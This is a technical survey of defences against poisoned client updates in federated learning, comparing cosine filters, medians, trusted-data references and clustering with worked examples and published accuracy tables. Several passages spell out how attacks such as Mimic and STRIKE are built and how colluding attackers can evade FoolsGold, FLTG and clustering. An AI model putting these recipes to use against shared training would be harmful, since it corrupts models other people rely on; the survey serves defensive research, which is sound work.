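Early in training, most clients benefit from the same changes to the model. Later, changes that help some clients often hurt others. For example, in a model with one parameter, x, the 40 majority clients might have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and the ten minority clients the loss (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1. The average loss is lowest at x = 0.2. The mean gradient there is zero, but each majority client still has a gradient of 0.2 and each minority client has a gradient of −0.8, which cancel because 40 × 0.2 = 10 × 0.8.

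| x | Majority gradient | Minority gradient | Mean | Majority score | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.79 | 0.01 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.81 | −0.01 | −1 | 1 |

Near the optimum, a tiny change in the model flips the sign of every score. A cut-off at zero accepts only the majority's gradients when x is above 0.2 and only the minority's when x is below, so the model keeps jumping back and forth across the optimum.

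If Adaptive Federated Averaging compared updates, it would remove the ten minority clients whether x was above or below 0.2. Their scores would be too low when x was above 0.2, and its check for high scores would remove them when x was below. The model would settle at x = 0, raising the average loss from 0.08 to 0.10. The majority's loss would fall from 0.02 to zero, while the minority's would rise from 0.32 to 0.50.

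When honest clients hold conflicting data, each client's gradient keeps its own steady direction, so the filter can exclude the same group of clients round after round. This differs from the late-stage failure that Che and colleagues describe, in which honest updates turn into random noise.

Che and colleagues write that judging a client's contribution by similarity "inherently rewards conformity" and penalises minority clients with rare features. But their late-stage defence assumes that honest clients' losses approach zero, so it treats a persistently high training loss as a sign of an attacker. In the example, the honest minority's loss at the optimum is 16 times the majority's, so the defence could also mistake the minority for attackers.

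The conflict disappears if the model is large enough to fit every client's data, because all the honest gradients then vanish together. Karimireddy and colleagues express this by assuming that the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean is at most B² times the squared length of that mean. They prove that training can then reach the optimum despite attackers if

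B² < 1 / (60cδ)

where δ is the attackers' share and c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 20% attackers, the squared length of the mean must be more than 12 times the average squared distance. The theorem covers rules with a proven error bound, which a filter based on the plain mean doesn't have.

They add that attackers become easier to spot as honest gradients draw closer together. This is true of distances, but cosine similarities may not improve, because the assumption limits how much honest gradients differ only relative to the length of their mean, which is also shrinking.

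### Unusual or malicious?

In the one-parameter example, the ten minority clients might be attackers who invented their gradients, and the server would receive the same numbers either way. If the ten are honest, the right answer is x = 0.2, and if they are attackers, it is x = 0. Any value the server chooses is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ζ² be the limit on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean, and let the loss curve upwards by at least μ in every direction. For any algorithm there are then cases in which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

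δζ² / μ

More rounds or more exact gradients can't remove this error. The result applies to a server that has only what clients send, so a server with outside information, such as trusted data, may do better.

### The Mimic attack

Attackers can exploit differences between honest clients' data without sending anything abnormal. In the Mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every attacker copies the updates of the same honest client throughout training. That client's data then count several times over, which reduces the weight of every other client's data.

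Suppose only 40 of 50 clients are honest. Thirty of them send (1, 0) and ten send (−0.2, 0.98). Without the attackers, the minority would score 0.13 and pass a cut-off of 0.1. If the ten attackers copy a majority client, the server receives the same 50 vectors as in the opening example, the minority's score falls to 0.05, and the filter removes the minority. A cut-off at zero can also remove honest clients. With 33 honest clients in the majority and seven in the minority, the minority's score is positive until ten attackers copy the majority.

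Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 5 attackers among 25 clients. In the non-IID runs, each honest client held only one or a few digits. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |

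The attack hardly affected the plain average, which still included every honest client. It harmed robust rules by making them exclude some honest clients. Centred clipping resisted this attack well, though the relocated attack described earlier defeats it.

The server can't distinguish a single copy from a real client, but a group of exact copies is easy to spot because separate clients almost never send identical vectors in a model with many parameters. The attackers can hide the duplication by adding a little noise.

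### Gradient skew

The opening example has one large honest group and one small one, but real clients may form many. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that clients who hold only a few classes send gradients in legitimately different directions, and that Krum may switch between groups or mistake a centrally placed attack for the honest consensus. *FedGreed* (2025) notes that when data are highly skewed, a single honest gradient can point far from the honest average.

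Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* that these differences typically follow a pattern they call gradient skew. Many honest gradients lie close together, but a scattered minority pulls the average of all honest gradients away from this dense group. In the opening example, the dense group is at (1, 0) and the average is at (0.76, 0.196).

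Liu and colleagues' evidence consists of plots that compress the gradients of 50 or 100 honest clients into two dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 plots, the dense group lies to one side of the average in each of six randomly chosen rounds. The plots are suggestive, but the compression is nonlinear, and they acknowledge that the plotted average may not be the average of the plotted points.

Most defences rely on dense groups of gradients. A common guarantee covers every group of n − f clients, where n is the number of clients and f the number of attackers. It requires the aggregate to be close to the group's average gradient, with a permitted error proportional to the group's spread. The tighter the group, the closer the aggregate must be to its average, even if the group contains attackers and leaves out honest clients.

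### How STRIKE works

Liu and colleagues built an attack called STRIKE on this observation. The attackers need to know the honest gradients. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, they proceed as follows:

1. They compute the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the 40 honest gradients. In a skewed distribution, the median usually lies on the same side of the mean as the densest region, so the direction from the mean to the median points towards the dense group.
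2. They select the 30 honest gradients that lie farthest in that direction.
3. They start from the average of those 30 and shift each parameter further away from the overall honest mean, in proportion to the parameter's standard deviation within the group.
4. They make the shift as large as possible without being farther from any of the 30 than the two most distant of the 30 are from each other. They can then multiply the shift by a further setting, ν.

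The 30 selected clients and the 10 attackers add up to 40, the number of honest clients the server expects. The remaining 10 honest clients look like the attackers.

Min-Max uses a similar distance limit but starts from the mean of all honest gradients. STRIKE starts from the dense group, so its starting point is already biased in the attacker's favour before it adds any shift.

In the version of the opening example with 30 majority clients, 10 minority clients and 10 attackers, the selected gradients are all (1, 0). Their standard deviation is zero, so the attackers also send (1, 0), which makes STRIKE the same as Mimic. If the dense group has some spread, the attackers can push beyond it. When that spread is isotropic, the limit in step 4 allows a push about as long as a typical deviation within the group.

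### What STRIKE did to existing defences

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six other attacks, including A Little Is Enough, Min-Max, Min-Sum and Mimic. In each test, 20% of clients were Byzantine. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-12, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, they divided each class among 50 clients in random, unequal proportions. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters, with each of 3,597 clients holding one writer's work. The table compares STRIKE with whichever earlier attack did the most damage to that defence (accuracies in per cent):

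| Defence | CIFAR-10, best earlier attack | CIFAR-10, STRIKE | ImageNet-12, best earlier attack | ImageNet-12, STRIKE | FEMNIST, best earlier attack | FEMNIST, STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.55 | 42.90 | 52.66 | 27.24 | 62.06 | 22.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.20 | 48.29 | 51.41 | 42.98 | 58.38 | 55.19 |
| Geometric median | 53.61 | 52.92 | 59.71 | 43.30 | 66.19 | 39.43 |
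| Aksel | 46.73 | 38.31 | 54.14 | 38.11 | 34.22 | 16.58 |
| Centred clipping | 51.00 | 50.67 | 11.35 | 8.33 | 72.12 | 18.88 |
| DnC | 60.81 | 59.16 | 59.78 | 53.40 | 75.40 | 17.56 |
| RBTM | 46.77 | 44.82 | 55.26 | 38.81 | 53.35 | 39.33 |

(Aksel averages the gradients closest to the median, and RBTM is a form of trimmed mean.)

STRIKE did the most damage in all 21 comparisons. Its largest gain was against DnC on FEMNIST, where accuracy was 75.40% under Min-Max and 17.56% under STRIKE. DnC finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the gradients farthest from the mean along it. In the opening example, that direction runs between the two groups. The minority is four times as far from the mean as the majority, so DnC would remove the ten honest minority clients.

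On CIFAR-10, STRIKE's advantage was below two points for five of the seven defences, often less than the variation between runs. The comparison favours STRIKE, because Liu and colleagues tried eight values of ν and reported the most damaging one, while A Little Is Enough, for example, had a fixed strength. That tuning can't explain a gap of 58 points, and on ImageNet-12 the default ν = 1 also beat the earlier attacks in most cases.

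They also tested two methods that make gradients more alike before a robust rule combines them. Bucketing averages clients' gradients in small random groups, and nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each gradient with the average of those closest to it. With mixing, STRIKE left accuracy on ImageNet-12 at 39.61% for the coordinate-wise median, 40.38% for the geometric median and 38.91% for DnC, all lower than without mixing. One likely reason is that the attackers and the dense group are among each other's nearest neighbours, so mixing strengthens their position.

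None of the defences scored clients by cosine similarity, so the experiments don't show how well STRIKE works against a cosine filter. The example suggests that it would work, because the attackers score 0.97 along with the majority, and any cut-off on low scores removes the honest minority first.

The gap between STRIKE and the other attacks narrowed as clients' data became more alike. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that making the data or gradients more similar could weaken STRIKE.

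### Attempts to keep unusual honest clients

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid discarding honest outliers. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by cosine similarity and learns a statistical model of how benign clients behave, to allow for their normal variation. It can protect clients with rare data only if that model includes them.

*FUSE* (2026) deals with systems that give more weight to clients for which the model performs poorly, by multiplying each update by a power of the client's loss. Honest clients with high losses then send long updates, so length is no longer a reliable sign of an attack. In the one-parameter example, multiplying each gradient by the client's loss at x = 0.2 would make the ten minority clients dominate the mean, and the 40 others would score −1. The defence avoids relying on the mean by using a small trusted data set to work out which mixture of classes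 could have produced each update.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to recover honest gradients that lie just outside the main group. Their server has no trusted data, but it knows that at least two particular clients are honest. Each round, it does the following:

1. It projects all gradients onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It groups nearby points, using distances between the known honest clients to decide what counts as near.
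3. It identifies the group that contains or lies closest to two of the known honest clients. It keeps the members of that group that are close enough to a known honest client, along with any isolated points, and discards all other groups.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the chosen group. These act as bridges to isolated points nearby.
5. It groups the points again, discards those that are still isolated, and averages the original gradients of the real clients that remain.

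On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the accuracies in per cent included:

| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough, 10% attackers | Min-Max, 10% attackers | A Little Is Enough, 60% attackers | Min-Max, 60% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.03 | 37.07 | 43.29 | 16.84 | 15.60 |
| FLTrust | 80.56 | 56.48 | 53.44 | 20.19 | 18.95 |
| FLGuardian | 81.40 | 80.38 | 80.12 | 16.56 | 16.58 |
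| EnCAgg | 81.57 | 81.01 | 80.58 | 80.69 | 80.39 |

With 10% attackers, EnCAgg did only slightly better than FLGuardian, which clusters measurements from each layer. With 60% attackers, only EnCAgg still worked, because it used the known honest clients to identify which group to trust. It also kept 94.67% accuracy when 60% of clients used an attack designed against it, while the next best rule kept 76.08%.

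These results are weaker evidence that EnCAgg preserves honest outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't describe a non-IID split for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they don't report how many honest gradients the server kept. On MIND, a news-recommendation task with real users, removing the network that generates the bridges reduced performance by only about 0.1 points, while removing the projection to two dimensions reduced it by about 0.7.

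EnCAgg also assumes that attackers form tight groups while honest outliers are scattered. The ten minority clients in the opening example break this assumption because they form a tight group far from the majority. Five nearby points are enough to form a group, so if the known honest clients belong to the majority, the server would discard all ten minority clients in step 3, before it generates any bridges.

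## Which repairs work, and what does each require?

The simplest repairs keep the cosine test and replace the mean with a reference that one long update can't drag away.

### The median as a reference

In the example where 40 clients send g and 10 send −5g, the coordinate-wise median is g, and it would still be g if the attackers sent −5,000g. Honest clients score 1 and attackers score −1, so a cut-off at zero keeps the honest gradients and removes the poisoned ones.

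Taking the median of each entry stops attackers from gaining influence through long updates, but they can still coordinate. If 20% of clients put their values on the same side of the honest ones, each entry of the median moves by about 0.32 standard deviations of the honest values. Attackers can make this small shift in every entry at once. If they know the sign of each entry of the true gradient G, and those entries are normally distributed, they can reverse the median whenever the signal-to-noise ratio S is below about 0.065. The corresponding limit for a mean of equal-length updates is 0.067, so the median is hardly any safer by this measure.

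Honest clients with unusual data also score lower against the median than against the mean. If the 40 clients with common data send (1, 0) and the ten with rarer data send (−0.2, 0.98), the median is (1, 0). The rare-data clients score 0.05 against the mean but −0.20 against the median, so switching from the mean to the median makes a cut-off at zero exclude all ten.

*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* tested a median reference in 2024, in a network without a server. Each of 20 participants exchanged whole models with eight neighbours and filtered what it received. Two of the 20 were malicious and added noise with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 to every parameter. All had IID data from MNIST. The honest participants' accuracies, in per cent, depended on how many of their neighbours were malicious:

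| Rule | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the median | 97.87 | 77.97 | 14.22 |
| Distance from the median | 97.60 | 96.53 | 94.78 |
| Clustering by pairwise cosine | 97.53 | 10.44 | 9.93 |
| The median itself, with no filter | 97.13 | 96.73 | 93.00 |
| WFAgg (combined filters) | 97.53 | 96.57 | 94.89 |

Adopting the median directly worked far better than using it as a reference for a cosine test. The paper suggests that clustering failed because the noise changes a model's length much more than its direction. That seems unlikely, because if honest parameters have a standard deviation of 0.05, this noise is almost three times as long as the model and turns it by about 70 degrees.

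A better explanation may be that the participants started from different random models. In that case, honest models were at first nearly at right angles to one another, while the attackers' noise shared a positive mean, which also pulled the median upwards. With the same standard deviation of 0.05, a rough calculation gives two attackers a score of about 0.5 and honest neighbours about 0.3. With one attacker, the scores are nearly equal. The same cosine filter reached 98.06% in the paper's test with a central server, where clients share a starting model.

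WFAgg accepts a model only if it passes at least two of three filters: distance from the median, cosine similarity to the median, and consistency with the sender's past models. WFAgg requires an estimate of the number of malicious neighbours. It succeeded in the tests because of the distance filter, but those tests covered only ten rounds on an easy task.

### The past as a reference

A server can also compare clients with the previous round's aggregate. Attackers can't change that vector during the current round, and it contains no client's current noise, so self-inclusion disappears. But honest clients score low when S is low. With 50 clients and S = 0.01, an honest client scores about 0.06 if G has hardly changed since the last round. If attackers shifted the previous aggregate, that shift also becomes part of the reference, which the relocated orthogonal attack exploited against centred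 clipping.

WFAgg's third filter instead compares each sender with its own history. It computes the distance and the cosine between a sender's current and previous models, and accepts the model if both measures are within one standard deviation of their recent averages. This catches sudden changes in behaviour, but an attacker that misbehaves in the same way every round passes. Used alone against the noise attack, the filter left accuracy at about 10%. Even an honest model would pass only 47% of the time if the two measures were independent and normally distributed.

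### A gradient from trusted data

In *FLTrust*, the reference is an update g₀ that the server computes from its own clean data, by default 100 examples. The cut-off at zero, the rescaling and the weighting by score combine into one formula:

aggregate = ‖g₀‖ × Σ (c_i × g_i / ‖g_i‖) / Σ c_i

Here g₀ is the server's own update, g_i is client i's update, and the score c_i is the cosine between them, set to zero if negative. As long as some client has a positive score, the inner product of the aggregate with g₀ is ‖g₀‖² Σ c_i² / Σ c_i, which is positive. Malicious clients therefore can't make the aggregate point against the server's update, however many there are, so an honest majority is no longer necessary.

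The 2020 experiments removed parts of the method in turn. They used MNIST with non-IID data, 100 clients and 20 attackers. The test errors, in per cent, were:

| Version | No attack | Trim attack | Scaled backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Negative scores kept | 28 | 90 | 94 | 90 |
| No rescaling | 5 | 8 | 94 | 6 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
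| Server's update added to the average | 7 | 10 | 8 | 94 |

(The Trim attack pushes the aggregate of a trimmed mean or median as far as possible against its normal direction. Training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error of 21%.)

The formula suggests that clipping is needed because negative scores can bring the denominator, which is the sum of the weights, to zero or below. If 80 honest clients score 0.1 and 20 attackers score −0.4, the weights add up to zero and the step becomes infinitely long. If the attackers score slightly lower, the aggregate reverses. The paper gives a different reason, that updates with negative scores would still harm the aggregate. But a negative weight reverses an update that points against g₀, so its contribution points the right way.

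### How secure is the trusted reference?

*FLTrust* includes an adaptive attack in which the attackers know everything, including g₀. They start from the Trim attack and improve each vector in small random steps, trying to move the aggregate as far as possible against its normal direction. On all six tasks, FLTrust's error under this attack was the same, to the nearest percentage point, as under the Trim attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 20% under both attacks and 18% without an attack.

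The defence may be strong, but the search for attacks was weak. It took 100 random steps per attacker, and most models had more than 100,000 parameters. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

The isotropic model shows where one might come from. Suppose the server uses the same batch size as the clients, 20% of clients are attackers, and each attacker sends a vector at 45 degrees to g₀:

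| S | Angle between g₀ and the true gradient | Honest score | Attackers' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18° | 0.91 | 16% |
| 1 | 45° | 0.50 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 72° | 0.09 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 84° | 0.01 | 95% |

When g₀ is noisy, honest clients score low because they don't share its noise, while attackers who know g₀ can copy it. At S = 0.1, these attackers can tilt their vectors to about 117 degrees from the true gradient while staying within 45 degrees of g₀. The aggregate then has a negative inner product with the true gradient, even though its inner product with g₀ is positive.

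Attackers who don't know g₀ can't do this reliably, so the server should keep its update and its trusted examples secret. It can also reduce the noise by using a larger batch than the clients do, but it has only 100 examples. With a gradient noise scale of 20,000 images, even the gradient over the whole trusted set would have S = 0.005. Because the server reuses the same examples every round, the error also tends to repeat instead of averaging out.

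The published convergence theorem doesn't settle the matter. Its proof bounds the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient by three times the error in g₀ plus twice the length of the true gradient. Even if g₀ were perfect, that bound allows the aggregate to be the exact reverse of the true gradient. As printed, the theorem also implies progress for learning rates arbitrarily close to zero, which can't be right.

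Trusted data also have to resemble the clients' data. *FLTrust* measured what happens when too many of the trusted examples come from one class. In the table, each pair gives the error without an attack and under the adaptive attack, in per cent:

| Share from one class | MNIST, non-IID | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5 / 6 | 11 / 14 | 18 / 20 |
| 40% | 6 / 8 | 12 / 16 | 18 / 27 |
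| 60% | 8 / 13 | 15 / 90 | 21 / 68 |
| 80% | 11 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |

At 60%, the method still has good accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when no one attacks it, but it is vulnerable to attack, which an operator who checks only ordinary accuracy would not notice.

Later tests of FLTrust have given mixed results. It came first in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, but in the 2026 tests of EnCAgg it lost 24 points on CIFAR-10 when only 10% of clients used the A Little Is Enough attack.

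In *FLTG*, Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the dependence on balanced trusted data. The server discards every client whose update has a non-positive cosine with the server's own. From the remaining clients, it picks the one whose update differs most in direction from the previous global model. This client becomes a second reference, and clients similar to it get less weight. The server then rescales the updates to the length of its own and averages them using these weights. Wen and colleagues tested five classic attacks and report that *FLTG* outperforms existing methods when the trusted data are very biased, and that it remains robust with more than half of the clients malicious.

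The second reference is a single client, though, and an attacker can get itself chosen. Let the server's update and all honest updates be (1, 0). One attacker sends (0.1, 0.995), which passes the first test but differs most from the rest, so it becomes the reference. Its accomplices send (0.2, −0.98). If the weight is 1 minus the cosine with the reference, each honest client gets 0.90 and each accomplice gets 1.96, more than twice as much.

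### Comparing clients with one another

Clustering clients by the pairwise cosines of their updates and keeping the largest group, as FLAME does, requires no reference update. A single huge update can't distort the comparison, but most clients must be honest, and their updates must be similar enough to form one cluster.

Clustering may not remove the attackers when S is low. Suppose there are 40 honest clients and S = 0.01, so two honest clients have a cosine of only 0.01. Ten colluding attackers all send the same vector, 45 degrees from G, which gives them a cosine of 1 with one another and 0.07 with each honest client. If the server repeatedly merges the groups with the highest average cosine, the attackers merge first and the honest clients then join them one by one. When two groups remain, one contains all ten attackers and 39 honest clients, and the other contains a single honest client,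 which the server excludes.

Özfatura and colleagues note that FLAME gives some protection against untargeted attacks but was not designed for attacks that accumulate over many rounds.

FoolsGold makes the opposite assumption, that clients whose accumulated updates are too similar are probably colluding. This is a sensible defense against the Mimic attack. Accumulating updates also makes it harder for attackers to hide a common push by adding fresh noise each round, because the push adds up faster than the noise. To hold the cosine between their accumulated updates to 0.5 after 100 rounds, two attackers need noise with ten times the norm of their common push.

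Attackers can hide more efficiently by adding fixed vectors instead of fresh noise. For example, ten attackers can each add a personal vector three times as long as their common push, with the ten personal vectors spread evenly and adding up to zero. Their updates are then exactly at right angles to one another, both in every round and in their histories. The personal vectors cancel in a plain sum, so the whole common push remains.

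FoolsGold also requires non-IID data. Honest clients with IID data share G, and after 100 rounds at S = 0.01 their histories also have a cosine of about 0.5 if G keeps its direction. FoolsGold would then reduce their weights because their histories are similar. It can't recognise a lone attacker either, because no other client has a similar history.

### Combining tests

SignGuard-Sim, the cosine variant of the defence that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, checks each gradient's length, signs and direction. The server rejects any gradient shorter than 0.1 times or longer than 3 times the median length. It also clusters the clients by the sign counts in a random 10% of the parameters and by a cosine feature, which is either the median of a client's cosines with all the others or its cosine with the previous aggregate. The server shortens any gradient longer than the median, then averages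 those that pass the length test and belong to the largest cluster.

On CIFAR-10 with 10 attackers among 50 clients, the average shares of gradients that the server accepted were:

| Attack | Honest gradients | Malicious gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ByzMean | 77.9% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 77.3% | 0% |
| Min-Max | 78.7% | 0.03% |
| Min-Sum | 77.5% | 0% |
| Reversed gradients | 76.4% | 9.8% |

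The crafted attacks, which defeat most distance-based rules, rarely got through. The crudest attack did best because it barely changes the balance of signs.

This repair discards more than a fifth of the honest gradients. Under ByzMean, the server averaged about 31 honest gradients instead of 40, which raises the squared length of the noise in the mean by 28%. Best accuracy was still 92.26%, compared with 93.16% for a plain average without an attack. Losing different clients at random does little harm when the data are IID, but with non-IID data the same clients could be excluded every round.

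Xu and colleagues also tested the components separately on CIFAR-10. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Components | Random vectors | Scaled reversed gradients | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limits only | 47.41 | 44.48 | 56.74 |
| Clipping only | 55.27 | 54.29 | 45.98 |
| Clustering only | 88.43 | 25.29 | 88.18 |
| Clustering and length limits | 93.17 | 92.43 | 93.21 |
| Clustering and clipping | 93.11 | 93.02 | 93.17 |
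| All three | 92.76 | 93.16 | 92.40 |

Clustering alone failed badly against scaled reversed gradients, and controls on gradient length alone failed against every attack. Clustering worked when combined with either length control, and adding both controls was no better than adding just one.

The convergence proof assumes that the filtered average stays close to the honest average, so it can't explain this success. Even if the server removes every malicious gradient, the bound includes a permanent error when data are non-IID, because the excluded clients' data no longer contribute to the average.

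All these results come from attacks designed without the sign test in mind. Xu and colleagues left the study of attackers who know the defence to future work. An obvious attack to test would be a shift with a random sign for each parameter.

### Giving attackers less noise to hide in

Momentum attacks the problem at its source, by raising S. Each round, a client updates its momentum and sends the result:

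new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × gradient

If G stays steady, the average keeps all of it, while independent noise partly cancels. S grows by a factor of (1 + β) / (1 − β). For 50 clients and a starting value of S = 0.01, the results are:

| β | S | Honest score | Attackers needed to reverse a mean of equal-length updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 29% |
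| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 45% |

These gains are the best case. With β = 0.99, the average covers about the last 100 rounds, and G may change direction in that time. Clients also have to take part regularly and store their momentum, which suits a data centre or a group of hospitals better than phones that the server selects only occasionally. Momentum can't average out lasting differences between clients' data.

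In the 2022 experiments by Özfatura and colleagues, higher momentum helped every rule they tested on CIFAR-10 with IID data. But even at a momentum of β = 0.99, their relocated attack cut centred clipping's accuracy by about 35%. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, accuracy fell by 40%. When the data were non-IID, centred clipping with high momentum and a small clipping radius failed to train properly even without attackers.

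Sequential centred clipping uses cosine similarity to separate colluders from one another instead of excluding anyone. The server sorts clients by their cosine with the previous aggregate and cuts the sorted list into clusters. It then forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster. It averages the first group and clips the result towards the previous aggregate. The clipped result becomes the reference for the next group, and so on through every group.

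With 25 clients and groups of three, the server makes three clusters of eight or nine. Five attackers who send the same vector have the same cosine, so they usually fall in one cluster. When they do, no group contains more than one of them. The moving reference is harder to predict than a fixed one, although the first group still starts from the previous aggregate, which attackers can work out.

Özfatura and colleagues report that with β = 0.9, accuracy is close to its level without an attack. They also report that the defence is weak when attackers are spread over several clusters, because some groups will then contain two or more of them. They say this spread occurs by chance when honest clients vary a lot, especially under the A Little Is Enough attack. Attackers who know the defence could also create it deliberately by giving their vectors different cosines with the previous aggregate.

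### Losses as evidence

A client whose goal conflicts with everyone else's can still send an update that looks ordinary. Secure-CHG's late-stage check uses the training losses that clients report to detect such conflicts. Che and colleagues found that the whole system cut the success rate of advanced backdoors by a factor of 2.3 compared with Krum and 2.0 compared with the trimmed mean.

The check relies on the loss that clients report, and a malicious client can report a low one. Che and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, so it can't recompute the loss. They do consider an attacker who knows the defence, but that attacker behaves well early on to build up trust and doesn't lie about the loss. The first version of AntiFLipper had the same weakness.

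A server with trusted data can measure the effect itself. It applies a client's update to a copy of the model and checks whether the loss on the trusted examples goes down. For a short step along a gradient g_i, the drop is approximately

η × ‖g₀‖ × ‖g_i‖ × cos(g_i, g₀)

where η is the learning rate and g₀ is the gradient on the trusted data. A short trial step therefore measures almost the same thing as FLTrust's cosine, multiplied by the lengths. A full-length step adds information about curvature, so it can expose an update that points the right way but goes too far. It costs a pass through the model for every client, instead of one inner product.

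Both tests can detect only harm that shows up on the trusted data. A backdoor that affects images with a sticker needn't raise the loss on images without one. *FLTrust* cites earlier work in which removing clients based on their effect on a validation set was ineffective in many cases. But Kritharakis and colleagues' loss-based ranking beat five other rules in 2025, so how well such methods work probably depends heavily on the attack and on how the server uses the losses.

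### When updates must stay hidden

Some systems encrypt updates, or require the server to prove that it filtered them correctly without revealing them. In these systems, the amount of computation a repair needs affects whether it is practical. For 50 clients and a model with a million parameters, comparing each client's update with the mean takes about 100 million multiplications, while comparing every pair of updates takes about 1.3 billion.

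A median needs comparisons as well as multiplications. Sorting 50 values takes more than 200 comparisons per parameter, and even checking a median that the server has already computed takes about 50. Comparisons usually take more computation than multiplications in such systems because they work on individual bits. The mean therefore takes less computation than the median, but it is the easiest reference to attack, which is why the equal-length scaling that Lesaignoux and colleagues apply to it matters so much. Their proof guarantees that the server followed the rule, but not that the rule excluded the right clients.

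### Estimators with proven limits

Statisticians have approached the problem without angles. They ask for a rule whose output stays close to the honest mean whatever the attackers send. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, express this as

distance from the honest mean ≤ b × √(largest variance of honest updates in any direction)

The guarantee weakens as the factor b grows. For the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, b grows with the square root of the number of parameters, d. With a billion parameters, √d is over 30,000, so the guarantee is almost meaningless. Better estimators keep b roughly constant, but the fastest earlier ones needed time proportional to at least nd² for n clients, which is far too slow for a large network.

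The fastest of the better estimators filter the updates in rounds. In each round, the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those far from the mean along it. The idea is that attackers can move the mean far only by creating unusual variation in some direction. Lee and colleagues made this practical with RandEigen, which finds the direction by a fast randomised method. It stops when the variation stabilises, so the server needn't know in advance how much honest updates vary. Its running time grows almost in proportion to nd. RandEigen was about 15 times faster than the earlier filter with 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000.

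RandEigen's proof requires fewer than one client in 12 to be malicious, but in experiments it also worked with 20% malicious clients. It countered all ten attacks that Lee and colleagues tried, including HiDRA, which two of them had earlier helped design to attack filters of this type. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by at most 2%. RandEigen is the best-supported alternative to a cosine filter here because it has both a proof and a test against an attack designed for filters of its type.

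The guarantee still depends on the noise. With 40 honest clients and isotropic deviations of length 1, the largest variance is about 1/40, with a square root of 0.16. At S = 0.01 the true gradient has length 0.1, so even with b = 1 the bound would allow an error longer than the gradient. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed through many small errors that never exceed the bound, which is how the A Little Is Enough attack causes much of its damage.

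The bound also doesn't protect honest minorities. In the example with 40 common clients and 10 rare ones, the direction of greatest variation runs between the two groups, and the standard deviation along it is 0.62. Excluding all ten rare clients moves the mean by half of that, 0.31, so an estimator with b = 0.5 could exclude them in every round and still satisfy its guarantee.
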